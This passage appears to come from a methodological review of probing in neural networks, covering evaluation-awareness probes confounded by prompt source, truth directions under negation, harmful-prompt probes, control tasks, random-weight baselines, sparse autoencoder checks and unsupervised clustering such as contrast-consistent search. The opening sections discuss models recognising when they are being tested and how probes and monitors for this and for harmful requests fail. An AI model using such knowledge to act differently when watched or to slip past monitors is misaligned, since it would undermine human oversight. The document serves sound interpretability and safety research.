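Both groups of deployment prompts came from ShareGPT and none of the evaluation prompts did, so a probe could label every prompt in the dataset correctly just by detecting whether it came from ShareGPT. Devbunova scored the second probe on a random 20% of the same data, so every source in the test set also appeared in training. Like a truth probe trained on many datasets at once, the second probe could add together one cue separating MuTual from ShareGPT and another separating original benchmark questions from DeepSeek-V3's rewrites. MuTual's first lines were also shorter than the chat messages, because the length matching covered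 only the standard probe's training data.

The perfect score on MuTual makes source recognition more plausible. The opening line of a dialogue contains little or nothing to show that it belongs to a test. If the text doesn't show this, the probe must be using something else that distinguishes these lines. For the same reason, the standard probe's score of 0% on them may not be a failure to detect evaluation.

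Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse. Neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. A model could reasonably treat these prompts as real, since they resemble what a malicious user might send. But if the second probe had learned a general concept of being tested, it would probably have flagged at least a few prompts from two well-known safety tests.

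A stronger version of the experiment would take deployment prompts from several sources, have the same model rewrite the benchmark questions too, and test the probe on sources not used to train it. It could also include a model with known evaluation awareness, such as the one Hua and colleagues trained to show it.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) reused Devbunova's prompts in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, a study of 37 open models. They first asked the models themselves to identify evaluations. On ordinary chat transcripts, the best model had an AUROC of 0.714. On the crossed prompts, the best of 32 runs reached only 0.622, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Format therefore distorts the models' own answers as well as the probes' results.

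They also trained probes for ten Gemma models on a separate dataset and tested them on the crossed prompts. At each model's best layer, the AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.75. This is far below the near-perfect results of Devbunova's second probe, as expected if that probe had learned its sources. Even these figures are probably too high, because the best of up to 47 layers was selected on the test prompts. Averaged over layers, the AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.60.

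Nayan and colleagues nevertheless argue that models have an internal signal for evaluation that persists when the format changes. In Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, they trained a probe on questions about whether the model was under its developers' oversight, then tested it on altered versions. The model's own accuracy fell from 0.575 to as low as 0.338, while the probe's AUROC stayed above 0.98. But the alterations only added a fixed instruction before or after each question and left the original wording in place, so a probe that had learned that wording would also have scored well. The result shows that the probe still works when text is added, but exchanging the formats of the two classes would be a much harder test.

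### Truth and the word "not"

Research on truth probes shows that adding a missing kind of input can change the structure researchers find. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier that separated activations from true and false statements well. All its training statements were affirmative, such as "The city of Paris is in France." When Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) reversed the truth of each statement by inserting "not", the classifier failed. They concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth only in the training data.

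One likely alternative explanation is that the probe detects whether the things named in a statement belong together, as Paris and France do, rather than whether the statement is true. Adding "not" doesn't change whether they belong together, but a match makes an affirmative statement true and a negated one false.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, trained on both kinds of statement and found two directions in several models. They describe the activation of a statement as approximately

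a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both cases. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P reverses for negated statements. The product τ·p is +1 exactly when the city and the country match, so t_P behaves like the rival property.

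The formula also predicts when a probe trained on affirmative statements will fail. From false to true, affirmative statements move along t_G + t_P, and a difference-of-means probe finds this direction. Negated statements move along t_G − t_P. Up to a constant factor, the movement that the probe sees in negated statements is

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe also works on negated statements. If they are equally long, the probe does no better than guessing on negated statements, and if t_P is longer, it classifies true ones as false and false ones as true.

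Bürger and colleagues found that t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated statements together. They also found that two dimensions were enough for statement types absent from their training data, including statements joined by "and" or "or" and statements in German. No analysis could have distinguished t_G from t_P using affirmative statements alone, because the two always vary together in those statements.

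Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* and found that the two-dimensional result depends on the layer. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning it almost always scored false statements above true ones. It generalised well only in the middle layers.

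The formula predicts this order if t_G grows with depth relative to t_P. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of the variation related to truth and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used in a closely related model, each explained about 0.33, and in deeper layers t_G explained more than t_P. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional subspace as a stage in the model's processing. A match between city and country fits the early probes' results better than sentence polarity, which Poulis and colleagues say these probes capture. Polarity is constant in the affirmative training data, so it can't help to classify those statements.

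### How general is a truth direction?

False statements are usually less common in text than true ones, and negated statements also help to separate truth from likelihood. In a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a 2024 forum post, one of the researchers who created the city statements reported that truth and likelihood were negatively correlated in the negated sets. For one large Llama 2 model, the correlation was −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for Spanish translations. Truth probes often still worked on these sets, which they couldn't have done by detecting likely sentences.

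Wording doesn't explain the transfer between topics either. *How High Is 0.6?* compares published truth probes for two Llama 2 models with classifiers that use only the words. After training on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, the word classifier scored 0.49 on Spanish translations and both probes scored 0.97, where 0.5 is chance. But when the training data contained only "larger than" and the test data only "smaller than", the probe for the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07. A probe that detects whether the first number is larger would also score far below chance, because when the first number is larger, the "larger than" statement is true and the "smaller than" statement is false. The probe for the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55, barely better than chance.

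Larger or more capable models may represent truth more consistently. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) presents preliminary evidence that directions consistent across logical changes such as negation appear only in capable models. Poulis and colleagues found that truth became readable at later layers on harder tasks, which required arithmetic or counting how many cities in a list were in a given country. The directions for these tasks also settled less clearly than those for simple facts. Instructing the model to judge correctness also changed the directions and could improve transfer between factual tasks.

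There is good evidence for a truth direction in the middle layers of several models that covers simple factual statements, both affirmative and negated. The evidence that one direction covers every kind of truth is weaker. Ying and colleagues, whose probes failed to transfer to sycophantic lies, erased chosen directions from the activations and found some truth directions common to all their domains, some common to only certain domains, and some specific to one. If this is right, whether researchers find a general or a narrow direction depends partly on which domains they include.

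Even the broadest of these directions could track what people generally believe instead of what is true. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* raises this possibility because language models learn mostly from human text. Statements about cities and chemical symbols can't test this, since accepted belief and fact agree about them. Common misconceptions do separate belief from fact, and the 2024 forum post reports that nearly all its best-transferring probes captured more than likelihood on TruthfulQA, a dataset of misconceptions. Its author still doubted that TruthfulQA can distinguish truth from human opinion, and one reader disputed some of the dataset's "true" answers.

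### Concept probes trained without the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how accurate a probe can be using only what tends to appear alongside a concept. They used the image classifier ResNet-50 and 148 concepts such as car, dog and building. For each concept, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with the concept and 50 without. They then collected 50 other pictures without the concept that the probe wrongly classified as having it. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from the original 50 negatives, so none of its training pictures were labelled with the concept.

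On held-out pictures, the ordinary probes detected the concept with 81% accuracy on average and the deliberately misaligned ones with 74%. Guessing gives 50%. A horse probe could therefore get most of its usual improvement over guessing from pictures that contain no horses. The pictures that maximised the car probe's response contained roads and vegetation.

The two probes for a concept also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for sink and toilet, two concepts that share a setting. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary probes rely heavily on spurious correlations. The cosine probably overstates that reliance. The second probe's positive examples were selected using the first probe, and both probes use the same negatives, so some similarity would arise even from accidents of the first probe's training.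 The 74% accuracy is better evidence, because such accidents wouldn't help on new pictures with independent labels.

The misaligned probe can also help to correct the ordinary one. With both vectors scaled to length 1, subtracting their shared component gives

v_cured = v_clf − (v_fp·v_clf)·v_fp

where v_clf is the ordinary probe's direction and v_fp the misaligned one's. In the car example, roads and plants became much less prominent. The subtraction can remove part of the concept too, if wrongly accepted pictures contain something car-like. A more direct remedy is to add the false positives to the training data as negatives. The researchers mention this option but leave open which works better.

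They also mapped which parts of a picture raised a probe's score. Probes for buildings often relied on the upper corners, possibly because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this reliance. Probes that weighted every position in the picture equally were much less prone to it.

### Prompts that only sound harmful

A probe for harmful requests may detect alarming vocabulary rather than harmfulness. Wang and colleagues found that such probes relied on trigger words and instructional phrasing, and that simple word counts matched their performance, as reported in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026).

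Tsatsos trained probes on four base models using XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which some safe and unsafe prompts share vocabulary. For example, it pairs a question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person. He tested each probe on a group of safe prompts and their unsafe counterparts held out from training. The probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier, so they clearly used more than the words on these prompts.

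The advantage was smaller on prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark that other researchers built differently. It includes 1,319 requests that sound harmful but are benign and 655 that are toxic. Here the text classifier's AUROC was 0.640, and the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.669 to 0.840.

At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59–81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips. But they flagged 29–42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. A test that used only ordinary instructions as negatives would have missed this weakness. The probes detect something besides the sound of harm, since they flagged toxic prompts more often than benign prompts that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that they partly detect the appearance of harm.

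The exact percentages depend on a threshold that he did not validate. When he instead chose a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, it caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The labels are also uncertain because they come from OR-Bench's own moderation process, and some requests labeled benign may need rechecking.

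## Checking that the probe did not create the signal

Even when the inputs are well chosen, the probe itself may be the source of the signal. The researcher trains it on the right answers, and with enough examples it can learn to work out a property that the network never represented. The Stanford NLP blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares this to photography. A classifier can learn to label a camera's pictures, but nobody would say the camera had learned to label them.

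The post gives the example of a network that distinguishes two classes of word where linguists distinguish three. If the activations also identify the word they came from, the probe can memorise each word's class and so separate all three classes. Its accuracy then does not show that the network merges two of them.

### More dimensions than examples

A linear probe with more weights than training examples can fit any labels at all. Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 gives the exact limits. Take N points in d dimensions, in general position, which here means that any d or fewer of the vectors are linearly independent. There are 2^N ways to label the points with two classes, and a plane through the origin can produce

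C(N, d) = 2 · [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1) ]

of them. For three points in a two-dimensional space, this is 2·(1 + 2) = 6 of the 8 labellings. If N is at most d, the sum includes every coefficient and the plane can produce all 2^N labellings. If N = 2d, the sum includes exactly half of the total, so the plane can produce half of the labellings.

Language models with about eight billion parameters often have activations of 4,096 dimensions. A probe trained on 1,000 such activations could fit any of the 2^1000 possible labellings, including one made by tossing coins, so perfect training accuracy is not evidence of a signal in the activations. The problem persists until the examples outnumber the dimensions by about two to one. With 8,192 examples, the probe can still fit half of all labellings, but with 8,600 it can fit only about five in a million.

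Held-out accuracy avoids this problem, since a probe trained on random labels does no better than chance on new examples with random labels. But it can still mislead if the researcher tried many probes and reported the best, or if the held-out examples repeat something from the training examples that the probe could memorise.

### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels shows how high a score luck and selection can produce. The researcher redistributes the labels at random among the examples, refits the probe and records its held-out score, then repeats this B times. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the field's statistics, gives the formula for the resulting p-value:

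p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

The smallest p-value that 20 shuffles can give is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 shuffles it is about 0.01.

The paper takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis, which found spots in the brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had run many tests without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the error with a version of BERT with random weights. Some components of the model's activations correlated "significantly" with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews, as one in twenty would by chance.

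If a researcher reports a probe's best score across 32 layers, each run with shuffled labels must also search all 32 layers and keep its best score. Otherwise, the comparison unfairly favours the real labels. Even a correct shuffle test rules out only luck. The probe may still rely on confounds or memorised words, because shuffling breaks their link to the labels as well as the concept's.

### Control tasks and selectivity

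Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a baseline for how well a probe can do by memorising words. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "the" might always have tag 10 and "cat" tag 37. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them in new sentences must have memorised them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

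| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |

All five probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the large multilayer ones could have achieved most of that accuracy by memorization. Using fewer hidden units, training on fewer sentences and penalizing large weights each improved selectivity at the right settings, but dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, didn't reliably improve it.

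Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the real task, not that it did. The probes' mistakes provide some further evidence. The multilayer probe often tagged singular company names ending in "s", such as Dataproducts, as plural, while the linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the multilayer probe combined a cue for plurals with a separate cue for names. If so, the probe constructed a distinction rather than reading one from ELMo.

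Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The probe may therefore be more accurate on the first layer only because word identities are easier to read there. Stanford NLP acknowledges that this reopens the question of which layer represents parts of speech better but does not settle it.

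The method needs some adapting for properties of whole statements, such as truth. The same statement rarely appears twice in a truth probe's data, but the same city may appear in many statements. A suitable control would give each city a random label and apply it to every statement about that city. This would test only whether the probe can memorise cities, so the researcher has to guess what the probe might memorise.

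### Networks with random weights

An untrained network still passes on much of the information in its input, which can raise a probe's score. To measure this effect, the researcher keeps the architecture, replaces the trained weights with random ones, runs the same inputs and fits the same kind of probe. Repeating this with many random networks gives a p-value by the same formula as for shuffled labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three probing tasks and reports that it removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

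For their baseline, Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word embeddings but left the layers that combine words in context untrained. A linear probe on this network reached 96.3% accuracy at identifying parts of speech. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.1%, compared with 97.0% on ELMo's trained second layer. However, the hidden-layer probe's selectivity was 8.8 on the trained layer and only 1.6 on the untrained network, which suggests that it relied less on word identity in the trained network. Similar accuracy is therefore poor evidence that training added nothing.

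What is randomised determines what the comparison measures. The ELMo baseline kept the trained embeddings, so it isolates the contribution of the later layers. Randomising the embeddings too would measure the effect of all the training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists alternatives that need less compute, such as randomising one block of the network or rotating the activations at random. Rotation is useful for checking claims about individual neurons, because it mixes them together, but it cannot check an ordinary linear probe, whose weights can rotate in the same way and give identical scores.

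If a probe does better on a trained network than on a random one, the difference must come from training, but training may have just made a confound easier to read.

### Random baselines for newer methods

Researchers run these checks on current language models. *What are They Thinking?* (2026), for example, retrains a concept probe with random labels and with random embeddings across the layers of seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The most surprising results concern sparse autoencoders, which find interpretable features without researchers choosing the concepts in advance.

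Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For a sample of features, another language model described what activates the feature, then used that description to judge whether a text's active tokens had been marked correctly. The AUROCs for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared, which shows that the measure can fail.

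The average description score does not show the difference between the random and trained networks, and one likely reason is that simple features are easy to describe. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while features in the deeper layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range, as abstract features would.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model trained and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed every feature's direction at a random value. In a second, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a third, they fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate a feature. On Gemma-2-2B, these baselines scored almost as well as fully trained autoencoders:

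| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts from features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The second version is less random than it appears. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. So autoencoders may still learn something despite the similar scores, but a high score is weak evidence that they have found the model's own features, as Korznikov and colleagues conclude.

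Their test on artificial data supports this more directly, because they knew which directions the autoencoders should recover. They built the activations from 3,200 equally common directions in a 100-dimensional space. Three of four autoencoder designs reproduced about 67% of the variance, yet one of these three recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth design recovered 99.9% of the directions. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is realistic, the fourth design recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

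### Control datasets

Training can leave a network with information about a property that its task does not require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested for this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by making a property useless to the network's task, which was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They took a large dataset and kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left 69,652 training pairs. Tense never varied in these pairs, so it could not help a network trained on them. They trained a second network on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, then probed both networks for tense.

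For one of the architectures, the probe was 82.8% accurate on the past-tense network and 82.9% on the mixed one, compared with 50% for guessing. The other architectures gave similar results, as did probes for whether a sentence's subject or object was singular. The probe could not have achieved this by memorising verbs, because none of the verbs in its test set appeared in its training set.

Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word embeddings. When the researchers started from random embeddings, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% in a network trained on the full dataset. Restricting the training pairs to the past tense made almost no difference, even with random embeddings. In an artificial task that depended only on the first letters of two strings, the researchers inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. A probe could still detect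 the "c" from the network's activations well above chance.

A probe's accuracy for tense is therefore no evidence that the network needs tense for its task. The experiment does not show whether the mixed-tense network used tense anyway. The control was also imperfect, because the automatic rules for tense matched the original benchmark's labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained. A larger obstacle for current work is that the method requires retraining the network, which few people who study large language models can afford.

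### Description length

A probe's accuracy doesn't show how difficult it was to extract the labels from the activations. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring this difficulty too, by treating probing as a communication problem. A sender and a receiver both have the activations, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, transmitting that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is close to zero when the probe confidently predicts the correct label.

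The receiver must also obtain the probe. In the online version of the method, which *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) also uses, the two sides build it together:

1. The sender transmits a first block of labels without a probe, at one bit per yes-or-no label.
2. Both sides train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses this probe to encode the next block, and both sides return to step 2.

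Suppose 800 labels are split into blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. On layer A, the probe learns quickly, and labels in the last three blocks take 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 bits each, for a total of 100 + 40 + 60 + 120 = 320 bits. On layer B, the probe needs more examples, and the code lengths are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 bits per label, for a total of 100 + 90 + 140 + 120 = 450 bits. Both probes predict the last block equally well, so a test after training would find little difference between the layers. The shorter description length for layer A shows that the pattern is easier to learn from that layer.

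*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a variational version that accounts for the probe's complexity directly. It adds the number of bits needed to encode the labels to a penalty that grows as the probe's weights move away from a distribution fixed in advance. A probe that memorises many separate cases needs finely tuned weights, so its penalty is higher.

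Voita and Titov conclude that description lengths are more informative and more stable than standard probe results. But a short description shows only that some pattern is easy to learn, and the pattern may be a confound. The number of bits also depends on the dataset, the type of probe and the block sizes, so it means little without a comparison, such as the description length for random tags or a random network.

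### Simple probes or strong ones

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Hewitt and Liang favour highly selective probes, and the most selective ones they found were linear or nearly linear. Alain and Bengio also chose linear probes, to measure how accessible information is. If the activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any property of the text, so its success reveals little about what the network has done with that text.

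Pimentel and colleagues (2020) argue for the most accurate probe available. On their view, probing estimates the mutual information between activations A and labels Y:

I(Y; A) = entropy(Y) − entropy(Y | A)

A probe's expected cross-entropy on new data can't be lower than entropy(Y | A). Subtracting that cross-entropy from entropy(Y) therefore gives a lower bound on the information A carries about Y. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so deliberately choosing a weaker one makes the estimate worse.

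The two sides are answering different questions, as a toy example shows. Suppose a property is present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear probe can classify at most three of these four points correctly, but a probe with a small hidden layer can classify all four. The information is fully present but not linearly accessible.

For many properties, the activations almost certainly contain the information, because the text determines the property and the activations preserve the text. A probe on an untrained network could then do as well as one on a trained network. Whether the information is accessible is a more interesting question, but a linear probe is only a rough guide to this, because the network's later layers are not linear and may use information that the probe can't read. When Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo for which word in a sentence each word depends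 on, their simplest probe was 89.0% accurate and a multilayer probe was 92.3% accurate. The gain might reflect real non-linear structure, but the multilayer probe was also 93.0% accurate on the control task, so memorisation could explain the gain too.

The choice of probe should depend on the claim. A developer who says that a model no longer contains some dangerous knowledge should test this with the strongest probe available, since a weak probe could miss what remains. A researcher who says that training organised information into a convenient form needs to use a simple probe and compare the result with one from a random network. A monitor should use the probe that performs best on realistic held-out data, among those that are practical to run.

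### Stability across seeds and samples

A probe can pass all these checks and still change when retrained. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so the random seed hardly matters. Without the penalty, and with fewer examples than dimensions, infinitely many boundaries separate the training data perfectly, and the result can depend on where training starts and when it stops. Multilayer probes can vary from seed to seed even with plenty of data.

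The results of every type of probe depend on the sample of examples. If a probe's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy on 100 held-out examples has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a lead of 3 points over a probe tested on other examples could easily be noise. To measure the effect of the training sample, a researcher can redraw the training examples with replacement, refit the probe many times and report how much the scores and directions vary. This takes little compute because the stored activations can be reused. If the scores are stable but the directions are not, the property is decodable, but the results don't justify interpreting any single direction.

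Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, proposes a criterion that a researcher can check before training a probe. It uses the matrix Γ, the average of hhᵀ over all activations h, and its k leading eigenvectors, which are the directions along which the activations are largest. The gap is the difference between the k-th eigenvalue and the next one. If Δ is the error in estimating Γ from a finite sample, a standard theorem limits the angle θ between the true and estimated subspaces:

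sin θ ≤ Δ / gap

Huang calls a probe stable if Δ is smaller than the gap. To estimate Δ, the researcher splits the data in two, computes the matrix for each half and takes half the size of the difference between the two matrices. For example, if the gap is 2 and the estimated Δ is 0.5, the subspace should be within about 15 degrees of the true one.

The evidence for this criterion is limited to artificial data. Huang tested it on samples of 100 to 1,000 points from two families of distributions, but not on a real network. The paper reports an abrupt change in the error rate at about 500 points, but its text describes a rise while its figure caption describes a fall. The criterion is also sufficient but not necessary for stability, so a probe that fails it may still be stable.

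A more basic problem is that the practical procedure computes Γ without the labels. The leading directions may reflect topic or text length, while the concept may lie along a direction in which activations vary little. The criterion could then be satisfied even though the subspace leaves out the concept. A probe trained on the full activations might still detect the concept, but the criterion would give no information about that probe's stability. Refitting the probe on resampled data tests its stability directly.

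## Telling real clusters in activations from artefacts

Researchers who have no labels for training a probe often plot the activations and look for clusters, meaning groups of points that lie closer to each other than to the rest. A cluster may reflect a category that the model uses, or it may be an artefact of how the researcher fitted a direction, grouped the points, chose the inputs or drew the plot.

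### A gap made by fitting the direction

Suppose a researcher randomly splits 200 activations into two groups of 100, computes the difference between the two averages, and plots the same activations along that direction. The plot will show two well-separated groups, even though they differ only by chance.

To see how large the gap is, draw n points for each group from one Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction. Each coordinate of a group's average then has variance 1/n, and each coordinate of the difference u between the averages has variance 2/n. Adding up the squares of all d coordinates gives

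|u|² ≈ 2d/n

Along the direction of u, the two averages are |u| apart. The points still scatter around their own group's average with a standard deviation of about 1, so the gap in standard deviations is

gap ≈ √(2d/n)

With d = 4,096 and n = 100, the gap is about 9. If the researcher draws 200 new points from the same cloud, splits them at random and projects them onto the original u, the expected gap is zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.14.

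Collecting more data shrinks the false gap slowly. Bringing it down to one standard deviation takes 8,192 points per group.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which reduces the apparent separation between random groups. To account for this, the formula needs an effective number of dimensions in place of d. This number is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of the squared variances, with the variances taken along the principal axes of the cloud. If it is 100, two random groups of 100 activations each appear 1.4 standard deviations apart instead of 9.

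### Testing clusters on the data that produced them

A clustering algorithm such as k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres until they settle, will divide any data into k groups. A researcher who then tests whether the groups differ will almost always find that they do.

One standard normal variable, cut at zero, is enough to show this. The upper half has an average of √(2/π) = 0.80 and the lower half −0.80, so the averages are 1.60 apart. The variance within each half is 1 − 2/π = 0.36, which gives a standard deviation of 0.60. With 100 points in each half, an ordinary t-test returns

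t = 1.60 / (0.60 · √(2/100)) ≈ 19

The usual significance threshold, a t of about 2, assumes that the researcher formed the groups without looking at the values, but here the values alone determined the groups.

Testing on new data reveals when a direction was fitted to noise, but it does not help here because the cut itself produces the difference. If new points from the same distribution are cut at the same place, the two groups are again 1.60 apart on average.

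The t statistic still contains some information. Two real clusters centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, give a t of about 30 after the same cut. The researcher needs to compare that 30 with the 19 obtained by cutting a single cluster, not with the usual significance threshold of about 2.

### Clusters that come from the inputs

Some clusters are real features of the activations and reproduce on fresh data, but are unrelated to the researcher's question. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed this for methods that try to find what a model knows without using labels.

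The best known of these methods is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues proposed. For each question, the researcher writes two texts that differ only in the answer at the end, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher records an activation for each text, then subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each of them and does the same for "No". This normalisation removes the trivial difference between the two words. Finally, a linear probe p learns to minimise

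[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when the probe is confident. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than knowledge to satisfy both conditions.

For any yes-or-no property of the question, some probe makes both terms of the contrast-consistent search (CCS) loss exactly zero. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it does not, and set p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The property could be whether the correct answer is yes, or whether the question mentions a fruit. The proof does not show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express it, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this by experiment.

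In one experiment, researchers asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, about the sentiment of film reviews from IMDb. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The unsupervised methods had identified sentiment well on the unmodified prompts, but their accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, once the words were added. K-means and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. The contrast-consistent search (CCS) probes varied with their random starting points, and many separated the two words perfectly.

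A more realistic distractor had the same effect. When each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. The probe may not represent Alice's beliefs, though. Farquhar and colleagues point out that it could be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt.

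In a third experiment, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion, by showing her misclassifying texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes gave her wrong answer on new texts about companies. PCA and k-means stayed accurate, but a plot of the activations showed four clusters, one for each combination of a text's topic and whether it was about a company. A researcher with only the plot could have grouped the clusters by either feature.

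Logistic regression trained on the correct labels worked well in all these experiments. So the activations still contained the information about the reviews, but it did not form the most prominent clusters.

### Why the distractor survives normalisation

"Banana" appears in both texts of a pair, so subtracting one activation from the other should remove it. A simple model explains why it doesn't. Let s be +1 if the text ends in "positive" and −1 if it ends in "negative", let q be +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, and let b be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". Suppose the activation is

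a = s·r + q·z + b·w + s·q·t + s·b·v

where r, z, w, t and v are directions. The term s·q·t represents whether the ending fits the review, which is what the researcher wants to find. The term s·b·v represents the combination of the ending and the added word. The difference between the two texts of a pair is

2r + 2q·t + 2b·v

The words' own direction, w, is gone, and normalisation removes 2r, which is the same for every pair. The last two terms remain because q and b are each positive for half the pairs and negative for the other half. If t and v are perpendicular, PCA returns the longer one, even if that is v. A comment on *Discussion*, a forum thread about the paper, reports that PCA plots show the combined direction surviving normalisation.

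In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) proposed a remedy that uses the unwanted clusters. They average the two activations of each pair, cluster the averages, and normalise each cluster separately. In the simple model, the average is q·z + b·w. If w is long, clustering separates "Banana" from "Shed". Within the "Banana" cluster, 2b·v is the same for every pair, so normalisation removes it along with 2r and leaves only 2q·t.

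The main results are for Mistral-7B, an open language model. "PCA" here is a classifier that uses the top principal component of the differences, and the last column shows results for a probe trained with labels.

| Prompts | CCS, before → after | PCA, before → after | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words added | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.51 → 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion added | 0.56 → 0.77 | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.85 |
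| True-or-false claims, plain prompt | 0.66 → 0.65 | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.81 |
| The same claims, "Professor Smith" prompt | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.79 → 0.79 | 0.81 |

Cluster normalisation recovers much of the lost accuracy for random words. It does not change the gap between the last two rows, where an introduction about a careful professor raises the accuracy of the unsupervised probes. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

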